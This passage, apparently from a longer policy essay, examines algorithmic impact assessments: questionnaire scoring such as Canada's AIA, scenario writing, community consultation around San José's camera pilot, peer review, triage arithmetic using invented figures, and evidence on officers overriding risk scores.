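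Using the forms then led students to raise issues they hadn't listed. Five students who used Microsoft's form named stereotyping afterwards, but nobody who used the other two forms did. Several who used the American form became concerned about children. In both cases, the form had prompted them to consider the issue. Some students also raised effects that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses, or began to suggest safeguards, such as keeping records so that someone could investigate failures. Half of the students changed their choice of the most urgent value.

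The study supports the claim by defenders of questionnaires that a fixed question can make people think about a harm they would have overlooked. It also supports critics, because nobody who used Canada's form or the American one listed stereotyping, even though the products were just as likely to stereotype people. Respondents may take a list of harms as a guide to what matters, so leaving a harm off the list could make them less likely to think of it. The study can't show whether that happened, because these students might not have thought of stereotyping without a form either.

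The average concern rating rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and the average excitement rating fell slightly, from 4.11 to 3.94. Of the 19 students who changed their concern rating, 15 became more concerned. Concern rose by about 0.08 points among students who used Canada's form and by just over 0.4 for each of the other two forms. In a group of 12, one student moving up by one point would produce a change of 0.08, so that figure is no basis for ranking the forms. Students who used Canada's form had the largest increase in the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts, at 0.42 points. The researchers suggest that this may be because the form had the most detailed section on safeguards.

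The students also criticised the forms. One who used Canada's said that "no question had us think critically about the accessibility of the system" or about which groups it might harm most. More questions could fill this gap, and the government has since added some on both subjects. Another student noticed that Canada's questions about safeguards were mainly about whether a procedure existed, not what it involved. Students who assessed the general chatbot, especially those who used Canada's form, found that parts of the forms didn't fit it. Rating the effects of a decision is hard when nobody knows what decision the product will be used for.

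Open questions can bring out any harm, but only if someone answering them thinks of it. This is the weak point in Selbst's argument. A student who used Microsoft's form said the quality of the result would depend heavily on the team's reliability and creativity.

The study has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The students had a one-paragraph description of each product and no experience of hiring or of the organisations they were pretending to work for. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. Canada's form was designed for government decisions, but the students applied it to a private company's product. Most importantly, every team used a form. An hour's discussion with classmates might have changed the students' minds without one, and a control group given the same time and a blank page would have shown how much difference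 discussion alone made.

The results also show what students thought of but not whether they were right, because nobody built the chatbots and so there were no actual harms to compare with the students' answers. A team could add ten issues after reading a form and still miss the one that would matter most to applicants.

### What more questions can reach

The current questions cover some parts of context better than others:

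| Part of context | What the 2025 wording covers | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | The kind of decision | Follow-up questions for that kind of decision |
| People affected | Tests for different groups, proxies, and who will be worst affected | Groups that the department didn't think to test |
| Place and institutions | Whether clients can challenge decisions, and past complaints about the service | Whether people in a particular place can get help |
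| Use by staff | Training about automation bias, and a log of overrides | How often staff accept a wrong output |
| Change over time | Monitoring, retraining and a log of changes | Problems that begin after the last assessment |

Adding questions could probably help most with harms that depend on the sector where a system is used. Hiring software and software that checks benefit claims each fail in fairly well-known ways. Officials could write a separate set of questions for each, but this would take more work and make scores harder to compare.

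Questions about the people affected can also help identify many harms, but their usefulness depends on what the department knows. It can't test a model's performance for people with a particular disability if it has no records of who has it, and collecting those records creates a privacy risk. A group may also be too small for a test to be informative. If a model has processed the files of only eight people with a rare condition and made no mistakes, its error rate for them could still be high. The department might learn more from talking to a few of those people than from the test.

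Respondents could put any of this information in the form's description boxes. A department might write that claimants in northern communities can't reach an officer, even though no question mentions the north. But written answers earn no points, so a department could describe the most serious harm in the assessment without changing the impact level. To change the level, the respondent would also have to reflect the harm in one of the ratings, which apply to the system as a whole. If a mistake would be trivial for 98% of clients and disastrous for the other 2%, neither "little to no impact" nor "very high impact" describes it well.

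A questionnaire can also miss harms because of when people answer it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate all the risks while a system is still in development. The required updates help, but only a change to the system's functions or scope triggers one outside the schedule, so a new law or a recession wouldn't. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where a system's surroundings change quickly. In its fourth review, it also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrule a system, and use those records to correct problems. This would help catch harms that nobody had predicted, because people can complain about harms that no question covers.

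How staff use a system is the hardest part to assess from a desk. Officials could easily add a question about how often officers accept a wrong recommendation, but a team at the design stage could only guess the answer. Even after launch, a log of overrides would show how often officers disagreed with the software, not how often they should have. Few overrides might mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking it. To tell the difference, someone would have to watch the officers work, or add files with known errors to their queue and count how many they caught.

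## How contextual assessment is done, and where it fails

An assessor who sat with the officers, or slipped test files into their queue, would be doing contextual assessment by observation. Other contextual methods rely on a written argument, stories or meetings.

### A written case with alternatives

The oldest of these methods is the narrative statement from environmental law, in which its writers compare a project with its alternatives and respond to public comments. For the employment insurance backlog, one alternative would be to send a letter to every claimant whose file the software closed. Suppose the software closed 80,000 files and 2% of those claimants were owed money. At the department's average of $900 each, those 1,600 people would lose $1.44 million. If letters cost $1 each and a quarter of the 1,600 replied, the department would spend $80,000 on letters and claimants would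 recover $360,000. All these figures except the $900 are invented, but a real statement would need similar ones. Readers could then dispute the 2% or ask why the department had decided against letters.

The same freedom lets authors argue for a decision they have already made. Data & Society (2024) gives the example of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, for which researchers wrote an impact statement in 1970, before construction began. Inuit leaders feared that the project and the influx of construction workers would change their whole way of life. The statement covered the ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine the social effects on the Inuit. The Department of the Interior wanted the oil, and the statement ended up justifying the pipeline.

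### Stories about the future

Scenario writing can bring in people from outside the project. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) describe the steps in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*. Researchers recruit developers, professional users and ordinary users, including people from marginalised groups, and explain what the technology can and can't do. Each participant writes a short story about its future effects, then answers questions such as who should prevent the harm. The researchers sort the effects into themes and can count how many stories mention each one. This produces a list of possible impacts, with stories that show how they might come about.

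The same researchers had already tried this with generative AI in the news. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected 156 stories from residents of the European Union through Prolific, an online survey panel. A third took part as news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. Each received £11 for a story of roughly 300 words, set five years in the future, about a risk or negative impact. The main character had to come from the writer's own group. The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that they suspected a chatbot had written. This left 119, of which 35 were by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers.

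Kieslich and colleagues sorted the effects into ten themes. Nearly every story described a decline in media quality, and all three groups often wrote about false news and job losses. News consumers wrote far more than the others about harm to well-being, such as depression after online harassment with faked images. They also wrote the most about losing trust in the news, while content creators concentrated on the quality of journalism. No content creator wrote about people losing their independence to machines, but a few people in each of the other groups did.

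These themes can be roughly compared with an expert list described in the study. Weidinger and colleagues identified 21 risks of language models from research papers, civil society reports and newspaper articles. Both lists include misinformation, discrimination and deliberate misuse. The stories describe effects on the news in more detail, including readers who give up on it altogether and editors who chase clicks. However, none of the ten themes covers environmental harm or leaks of private data, which are on the experts' list. Weidinger and colleagues were studying language models in general, so the comparison can't show which method finds more harms.

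*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) reports a second study, which asked people in the United States to write stories about personal chatbots and let them describe good effects as well as bad ones. Of the 106 usable stories, 47 described benefits to individuals but only five described benefits to society. Forty described harms to individuals and 26 described harms to society. White participants were more likely than others to describe harms (59% against 44%). This was the only statistically significant difference between groups, and the researchers treat it as exploratory because the sample was small.

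The counts measure how many people thought of an effect, not how likely or serious it is. One participant wrote about a falling birth rate and another about people abandoning religion. Either idea could be fanciful or a risk that everyone else missed. The instructions also influence the results. Before writing about the news, participants read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three then appeared in the stories. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that biased instructions can produce equally biased stories.

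Scenario writing doesn't always involve affected people. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing researchers use the method, non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in only 20% of the works and with experts in another 27%.

### Meetings with community groups

Community-based assessment relies on conversation. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with a coalition of government agencies, describes a procedure for city staff without a large technical team. The staff first choose which local organisations to approach. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan* recommends organisations that serve vulnerable or marginalised people, or workers the system will affect.

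Staff then hold two sessions with each organisation. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI. In the second, staff present the system for ten minutes or more, and participants spend an hour discussing their hopes, expectations and concerns. Staff analyse what they heard and write a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the participants. The best time to start is when the project is still an idea, but staff can also start during a pilot or after a public row.

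The procedure is meant to uncover false assumptions, unanswered questions and risks that the city can deal with before launch. It does not quantify a system's effects. In Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), the lab's staff explained that they had come to think of their work as "impact engagement" rather than impact assessment.

The lab developed its approach through three pilots, with the city of San José in California, a South African service for survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco. Participants warned that a system could retraumatise survivors and that people could become dependent on a wellness chatbot. Data & Society concludes that technical audits alone would have missed these risks and that participants didn't need technical expertise to identify them. This is plausible, but the lab is assessing its own method.

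### San José's cameras

In July 2023, San José's city council told staff to find out whether object detection, software that recognises things in images, could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking limit. The pilot began that December. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reports that a city-owned Toyota with half a dozen small cameras drove through the south of the city, and four companies used their software to search the footage for potholes, rubbish, and cars and recreational vehicles (RVs) that people lived in. One company's software searched for clues such as litter, rows of parked RVs or a coffee maker on a dashboard.

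Officials described the purpose in different ways. The city's chief information officer said finding these vehicles would show officials where to send homeless outreach teams. The mayor said the city needed to know where the vehicles were "so that we can manage them". The council had recently agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 RVs.

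The City of San José had published rules for the pilot's data. Its *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* lists authorised uses including finding potholes, graffiti, parking violations and abandoned vehicles, but doesn't mention homelessness or vehicles that people live in. The rules barred the city from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate their immigration status, although the police could ask for stored footage. Someone completing a scored questionnaire from this description would have had little reason to consider that a person might lose their home.

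The city's digital privacy office expected public concern and was already working with the lab on an assessment. The lab heard mostly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, and the city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people. Residents wanted to know whether the software was for enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services, and many feared that the city would use it to penalise people. They also raised high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, and questioned whether the city was doing enough to prevent people from losing their homes. That last question couldn't have come up in an accuracy test, because anyone running one would have taken the project's purpose for granted.

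While this work was under way in 2024, Todd Feathers revealed in a front-page *Guardian* story that the companies in the pilot were training their software to recognise tents and lived-in vehicles. He described the project as the first of its kind in the country. An Oakland advocacy group called it dystopian, and city staff told another news outlet that they would reassess the pilot. According to Young and Kneese, the city then shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. They write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents but was more successful in getting the city to respond.

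Other accounts make the cause less clear. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the city's own status report and attributes the removal of encampment detection to limited capacity and privacy concerns. Public input was one of the city's four criteria for evaluating the companies, along with availability, performance and how well the technology fitted the city's processes.

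The software also worked badly, detecting lived-in vehicles with only 12.5% accuracy, compared with 97% for potholes. If this means that it found one lived-in vehicle in eight, outreach teams would have missed most of the people they were meant to help. If it means that one flag in eight was correct, they would have made seven wasted trips for every useful one. The city had a good reason to drop this use even without the assessment or the newspaper.

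It's also unclear how completely the city dropped the search for lived-in vehicles. The City of San José's September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still described the cameras' AI as trained to spot them. That description may only refer to how the pilot began, but residents who read it could reasonably have thought the search was continuing.

The assessment gave the city a purpose that residents supported, but it couldn't lower rents or create places in shelters, and it gave nobody the power to stop the pilot. Young and Kneese conclude that such assessments help bring people together and document their concerns but rarely include a way to make an organisation act. They recommend that future assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and treat a slower timetable as valuable because it gives staff time to reflect and negotiate changes.

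They also recommend holding some sessions in public and publishing early findings. The lab's partners in the city thought this could have addressed some of the concerns in the *Guardian* article. The last recommendation, to work with journalists and advocacy groups, is harder to carry out because assessors often need a close partnership with the developer to see the system at all, and a developer may not want a partner who briefs reporters.

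The city has continued to ask residents what the cameras should look for. In February 2025, it held community meetings with presentations in four languages. Kolkaila, a fellow working with the city's IT department, writes in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* that complaint records show where residents report problems, which may not be everywhere problems exist. At one event, residents suggested looking for uneven sidewalks and overgrown vegetation.

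### What it costs

Version 0.10.0 of Canada's questionnaire took at least 35 minutes to complete, while a community-based assessment with five organisations would need ten sessions, or about 15 hours of meetings. If 12 people attended each session, the meetings would take 180 person-hours. Data & Society also lists interpreters, childcare, snacks, gift cards for participants, a payment to each organisation and extensive outreach. Assessing all 409 systems in Canada's register this way would take 4,090 sessions. Many wouldn't need such an assessment, but assessing even a tenth of them would take about 400 sessions.

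Scenario writing costs less per participant. Payments for the 156 stories about the news came to £1,716 before bonuses. The Americans who wrote about chatbots took 45 minutes on average and received $9.75 each. Researchers then have to read and sort all the stories, and neither study reports how long that took. Kieslich and colleagues accept that the method can be expensive but argue that protecting people from harm doesn't have to be cheap. That is a good reason to pay for a thorough study of a dangerous system, but it doesn't help a government decide how many such studies it can afford.

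Narrative statements also take a long time to read. At two minutes a page, a 20-page form takes 40 minutes, a 300-page statement takes ten hours, and the thousand-page statement that Selbst mentions would take more than 33 hours. A regulator could set a page limit or require a plain summary, but the writers would then have to decide what to leave out, and they might leave out the harm that mattered most to a particular reader.

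### Who gets invited

The results of a contextual assessment depend on who takes part. Tami Rule, 56, had direct experience of San José's problem, having moved into an RV after a fire destroyed her apartment. In an article carried by Governing, she said her biggest concern was people gawking at footage of the belongings she and her husband kept outside. Advocates were more worried about towing and sweeps. Both concerns are reasonable, but an assessor who spoke only to advocates might have missed hers.

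Residents also disagreed about what the city should do. Students at a local high school urged officials to go ahead with the RV ban, saying homeless people had broken into school buildings and left needles on lunch tables. As Data & Society acknowledges, the word "community" can hide differences of opinion and power. Researchers who decide which communities to include also risk repeatedly asking the same advocacy groups for unpaid work.

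Online recruitment has different gaps. Kieslich and colleagues analysed stories about the news by 119 people, of whom 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The average age in each group was between 30 and 35, and all the writers had said they spoke fluent English. A few stories featured old or illiterate people who were easily misled by fake news, but such people were unlikely to be among the writers.

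People who do take part may struggle with the material. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) found that technical language easily overwhelmed the community members who helped to design the toolkit, while data scientists wanted fuller descriptions of the same systems. Officials can struggle too. In the team's earlier research, city staff in Seattle did not consider any of their surveillance technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning. An introductory session can help, but whoever teaches it also influences what participants worry about later.

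Data & Society proposes handling the problem of selection by starting with the people a system is most likely to harm, because solving their problems tends to help others. Its example is the curb cut, a ramp from the sidewalk to the street. Cities built curb cuts for wheelchair users, but they also help people with strollers. The example works because a ramp takes nothing away from anyone else. In San José, people living in RVs wanted somewhere to park and the students wanted them to leave, so officials would still have had to choose between them.

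Even a poorly chosen group may know things that the department's staff do not, so a contextual assessment that leaves people out can still find more than a questionnaire that officials complete alone. But the assessment does not show who was left out, and a long report full of residents' quotations can look more representative than it is.

### Would another team find the same harms?

Two teams could study the same system and produce very different reports because they met different people or asked different questions. None of the studies of scenario writing or community meetings discussed above reports how often independent teams agreed. In the news study by Kieslich and colleagues, two of the three researchers separately sorted the first 30 stories and then discussed their differences. One of them sorted the remaining stories, and all three agreed on the final categories. Some inconsistencies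 remained. For example, the text says that only technology developers raised security, but the list of impacts also credits the theme to news consumers and quotes one of their stories, about a hacked radio station.

Researchers could measure agreement by sending two teams to assess the same system separately. Suppose the first team found 12 serious harms, the second found ten, and six were on both lists. Together they would have found 16. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation gives

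N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

where N is the total number of harms. By this estimate, both teams missed four. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would probably notice the obvious harms, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Assessments of different systems are also difficult to compare. A report on San José's cameras and one on a wellness chatbot might have no categories in common, so a regulator couldn't tell which system was more dangerous. Kieslich and colleagues concede that their method doesn't produce standard metrics, but reply that checklists and scales for impacts such as harm to human rights also depend on the assessor's judgement, and that reducing a harm to a number can remove the context that makes it understandable. This is a fair criticism of scores, but a regulator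 who reads 50 unrelated scenarios still has to decide which system to deal with first. Kieslich and colleagues want scenario writing to add to existing assessments, not replace them.

### Who controls the assessment

A developer that chooses the assessor, pays for the work and controls access to the system has considerable influence over the result. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) point out in *Obligations to assess* that a proposed US law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have put companies in charge of their own impact assessments. Companies would have had to consult outsiders, including representatives of affected groups, unless this was too difficult. Even when companies did consult them, affected people's views would have reached the company through advocacy organisations, which have concerns of their own.

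Outside assessors face a similar problem. Data & Society wrote in 2024 that one of its biggest concerns was even appearing to "rubber stamp" harmful systems, but that it needed access to systems to develop its methods. If an assessor criticises one company harshly, the next may refuse to cooperate.

Stronger enforcement could solve many of these problems. A regulator could choose the assessor and charge the developer a fee, so that the assessor wouldn't lose future work by writing a critical report. It could also reject the vague, defensive prose that Selbst expects from companies, and require specific figures in narrative statements, such as how many underpaid claimants each alternative would miss. It could do much less about the cost of talking to people, the disagreements among them or the variation between teams, because those come from studying each system in its own setting.

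A regulator could also require a public reply to every serious concern before launch. San José asked residents for their views, but Data & Society found across its pilots that findings affect decisions when there is outside pressure, such as news coverage or a policy mandate. If the city had owed residents a written reply, it would have had to explain, before a newspaper reported on the issue, how it planned to use the locations of their homes.

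## Using the score to choose which systems get a closer look

No government could carry out an assessment like San José's for every program it runs, so it needs triage, a quick first assessment to decide which systems get a closer one. Assessors put every system through the same questionnaire, then study only those that score at the higher levels. For this purpose, the score doesn't have to measure harm precisely, as long as the dangerous systems score high enough to be studied.

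Scoring a harmless system too high means somebody wastes a few weeks studying it. Scoring a harmful system too low is worse, because the system then seems safe and nobody looks at it again.

### Hundreds of models and too few engineers

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) show why an organisation with many systems can't study each one in depth. They worked with a company that streams music and podcasts in more than 180 countries and runs hundreds of models. They analysed 107 assessments of the software behind its recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, and interviewed eight engineers, product leaders and staff who helped teams with the assessments.

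The form had more than two dozen questions. Teams described, for example, the realistic worst case if their system made mistakes, and said whether they had measured unequal results for listeners or artists. A trained representative reviewed the answers and wrote a plan for fixing the problems. The company intended the assessments to show where it needed a deeper technical study, more specific guidance or an outside review, not to serve as a full audit of each model.

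Many teams struggled to follow up even on problems they had identified themselves. They often lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests alongside their other product commitments. Some had inherited old systems that few people still understood. Others lacked the data for a test, or ran software that had to assemble its content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis they could do. Teams asked for a scorecard for deciding which harms to work on first, and for guidance on how rigorous to be with internal systems compared with user-facing ones.

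Suppose a company has 300 models and a close study of each takes 20 working days. Studying them all would take 6,000 working days, or a year of full-time work for about 27 people, and many of the models would have changed before the work was done.

The study also shows two ways that triage can go wrong before anyone adds up a score. Product teams had already identified the assessed systems as high priority, so the study can't show what that selection left out. Teams also found it hard to anticipate harms when their system was one part of a longer chain. A model that labels songs by genre might look harmless to the team that runs it, while another team's model uses those labels to decide which artists get recommended and therefore paid. If each team assesses only its own part, every part could get a low score.

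Ashar and colleagues report that the process led to better recommendations, less use of data and extra safety mechanisms. But they didn't study the systems that weren't assessed, and they leave direct contact with people who had experienced harm to future work. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on why companies need triage than on whether this company chose the right systems to assess.

### Canada's duties at each level

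Canada's AIA is already used for triage, because the impact level determines how much further scrutiny a system gets. The table shows the main duties in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive. The population analysis in the table is Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a system affects different groups.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
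|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Population analysis | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
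| Explanation | General, published | Given to each client refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Special approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Systems at Levels III and IV also need plans for what to do if the software becomes unavailable.

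The boundary between Levels I and II is the most important one for triage, because a Level I system doesn't have to be examined by anyone outside the department or studied for its effects on different groups. Employment and Social Development Canada rated the employment insurance software at Level I, so it needed neither check.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed requiring notice and staff training at every level and having a senior official approve Level I and II systems before launch. The draft did not require peer review or population analysis at Level I.

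A system's level can change only when the department completes the form again, which it must do before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after any significant modification. Otherwise, each department sets its own review schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes or affect many clients, and for those at Levels III and IV. If a system is wrongly given a low level, the mistake may therefore also take longer to be noticed.

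### What a peer reviewer examines

A system that scores at a higher impact level gets a closer look, which is mostly an expert's review of documents. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the answers on the form against the available evidence to confirm the level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should pause until the department has dealt with the errors, because the level determines all the other duties.

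Reviewers then look at data quality, tests for bias, privacy, security, the choice of model and the department's plans for running the system. They should have access to the model where possible, but they don't have to repeat the department's tests. In their report, they list major and minor problems and state whether the level is right. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

The department selects the reviewer, who needs at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. It may pay the reviewer, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, along with personal ties and earlier work on the system. The guide also includes a warning against departments reviewing each other's projects, since each might review the other too leniently. The department must assess and manage any conflicts before it signs an agreement.

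A senior official considers the report and the department's response before launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. It must publish the review or a summary, but the guide only encourages it to publish its response. Departments didn't have to publish the review in 2022, when Bitar and colleagues examined the rules and noted that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive.

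A peer reviewer could catch the contradiction in the employment insurance form or question its 90% success rate. A reviewer who only read the documents would be much less likely to learn that claimants in a remote town couldn't reach anyone by phone. The population analysis might reveal this, and so might consulting affected groups, which the guide recommends but doesn't require. So even the systems Canada selects for a closer look may not get a contextual assessment.

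### Counting the harms that triage misses

An invented example shows how errors at the two stages combine. Suppose a government has 1,000 systems, and 100 of them do serious harm that depends on the local setting. The questionnaire sends 250 systems for close study:

| | Serious local harm | No serious local harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for close study | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not sent | 30 | 720 | 750 |
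| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

Assume that a close study finds the harm in 80% of the harmful systems it covers. Assessors would then find 56 of the 100 harms and miss 44. Of those 44, 14 would be in systems they studied closely and 30 in systems they didn't study closely because of the questionnaire scores.

The share of harms found is the share that gets past the questionnaire multiplied by the share that the close study detects:

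0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

Improving the close study won't reveal harms in systems left out because of their questionnaire scores. Even if assessors found every harm in the systems they studied, they would still find only 70.

Even so, triage finds many more harmful systems than random selection. A random 250 systems would include about 25 of the harmful ones, and assessors would find 20 of them. They would find 80 if they studied all 1,000. With the questionnaire, the government can therefore find 70% of the harmful systems that a complete study would find, while closely studying a quarter as many systems.

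The result depends heavily on how thorough the closer look is. If assessors only reviewed documents quickly and detected 40% of local harms, they would find just 28. A government could then report that it had examined every high-scoring system even though it had missed nearly three-quarters of the serious harms.

The missed systems would also be hard to notice. Only 30 of the 750 low-scoring systems (4%) are harmful, compared with 28% of those sent for study. An official who knew a few low-scoring systems well would probably find nothing wrong with any of them and conclude that the questionnaire worked.

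### Checking some low scores at random

To find out how often the questionnaire fails, somebody has to study systems that it didn't select. Suppose the government picks 10% of those 750 at random. Those 75 systems would contain three harmful ones on average, and close study would find 2.4 of them, a low yield for 75 more studies.

The main benefit is an estimate of how many harmful systems the government missed. If assessors find harm in an average of 2.4 out of 75 systems, they would expect to find it in 24 of the 750. Because they detect only 80% of harms, the true number is about 24 / 0.8 = 30. The government could then compare the roughly 30 it missed with the 70 it caught, and examine what the missed systems had in common.

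One year's sample would give only a rough estimate. Each harmful system found in the sample represents about 12.5 among the 750, so finding one would suggest 12 or 13 misses and finding four would suggest 50. There is also about an 8% chance that assessors would find none, which officials might take as proof that low-scoring systems were safe. Combining several years of checks would make the estimate more precise, if the questionnaire hadn't changed much.

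Sampling would also require a complete list of systems. The November 2024 draft would have required departments to send the Secretariat a summary of how each system met the rules before launch. A duty like that, which applies at every level, would give the Secretariat a list of the systems that departments think the rules cover, but the list would omit any that departments had wrongly excluded.

Sampling decisions instead of systems takes less work. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, recommends manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions to look for bias or discriminatory effects. An officer could recalculate the payments in 200 closed employment insurance files without organising a full study. This would reveal wrong payments but not a harmful rule that the software applied correctly.

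### Letting one answer force a close look

The government could also send a system for closer study because of one answer, whatever its total score. Mistakes by the hypothetical medicine program that scored 30 points could kill patients, but its low score for data kept it at Level I. A rule requiring close study of any system with a very high impact on health would have sent it for study anyway.

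The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* similarly combines a screening step for automated decision-making systems with a list of systems that always need an assessment. Officials can define the list's entries by facts, such as whether a system can refuse a benefit without an officer's involvement, and these are harder to understate than a severity rating.

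If such a rule added 50 systems to the 250, and 12 of those 50 were harmful, assessors would find about ten more harms, almost as efficiently as in the original group. But a rule can only use answers on the form, so it wouldn't help with a harm that no question covers. A rule that relied on a severity rating would also make it especially tempting to understate that rating.

### Lowering the threshold

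Lowering the score at which a system gets a close study would help if many harmful systems scored just below it. Suppose the government lowered that score enough to add 150 systems, and 15 of the 30 missed harms came from those systems. Assessors would then find 12 more harms.

However, a harm specific to one setting may have no effect on the score. If the 30 harmful systems were spread evenly among the 750, the extra 150 would contain only six of them. Assessors would find about five, no more than if the government had picked the 150 at random.

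| Extra systems to study | Number of studies | Harms found | Studies per harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original 250) | 250 | 56 | 4.5 |
| Those with one alarming answer | 50 | 9.6 | 5 |
| Those just below the threshold, if harm is concentrated there | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Those just below the threshold, if harm is spread evenly | 150 | 4.8 | 31 |
| A random 10% of the unselected | 75 | 2.4 | 31 |

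These figures depend on the assumptions, but a government could replace them with real ones. The random checks would show whether the harmful systems the questionnaire missed had scores close to the threshold. If so, lowering the threshold would be worthwhile; otherwise, the money would be better spent on new questions or more random checks.

### Reopening a case after complaints

People can complain about a harm that no question covers, so complaints could reveal systems that the other repairs miss. A government might require a new assessment after, say, five similar complaints about a system in one year. The November 2024 draft would have had departments act on complaints, but it didn't make complaints a reason to reconsider the impact level.

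Reopening cases after complaints works least well for systems that the questionnaire wrongly screened out of close study. Under the April 2023 rules, departments had to tell clients about automation only at Level II and above. In the invented example, suppose clients complained about half of the 14 harms that assessors missed during close study, because they knew about the software, but only a tenth of the 30 that the questionnaire missed, because they had received no notice. Complaints would then reopen ten cases, but only three would involve systems that had escaped close study.

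Notice at Level I would therefore improve triage as well as being fair to clients. It still wouldn't prompt complaints from people who can't tell that anything went wrong, such as a claimant who never learns that a recalculation would have paid more. Complaints also come only after someone has been harmed, whereas the other repairs could reveal the problem before launch.

### Who may change the level

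A reviewer may think that every answer on a form is correct but the level is still wrong, and want to override it by setting a different level from the one the points produced. Canada's peer reviewers can challenge an answer and ask the department to correct the form, but the guide doesn't give them the power to override the level. The medicine program's answers were all true, so a reviewer could at most describe the danger in the report. In practice, the program wouldn't have a reviewer, because Level I systems don't get peer review.

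In the Australian Government's assessment tool, an approving officer signs off the assessment, including the inherent risk ratings, which makes a named official responsible for the risk level. But the tool doesn't specify what other role that officer may have in the project, so the approver could be someone who wants the system to go ahead.

The argument for allowing overrides is an old one in psychology. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury. But people who are free to ignore a formula may do so too often, because they treat less important facts as if they were equally decisive.

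### What happens when officers override a score

The most relevant evidence comes from criminal justice. Probation and prison staff use scored questionnaires to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, and many of these tools let staff change the resulting risk level. Researchers can then check whether the original or the changed level predicted reoffending better.

*Level of Service* is a family of such questionnaires. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that staff using the version for Ontario, Canada, overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and that 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level.

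The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unchanged ones. The researchers tested this with receiver operating characteristic analysis, which measures how well a tool ranks people who reoffended above people who didn't. Use of overrides also varied with gender, race and type of offence, and the researchers recommended using them more cautiously and consistently.

Other studies suggest the same. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, 2022), a study of the version for young people, cites it as one of several studies in which overrides made a tool's predictions worse. The tool's designers meant overrides for exceptional cases, so Ontario's override rate of nearly one in six looks high.

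Raising people's risk levels can make predictions worse. Suppose a questionnaire puts 100 people in a low-risk group, of whom 10 reoffend, and 100 in a high-risk group, of whom 40 reoffend. Officers then move 20 people from the low-risk group to the high-risk one, and two of those 20 reoffend, the same 10% rate as in the group they left. Reoffending in the high-risk group falls from 40% to 35% and stays at 10% in the low-risk group. The chance that a random reoffender has a higher risk level than a random non-reoffender, counting ties as half, falls from 70% to 66%.

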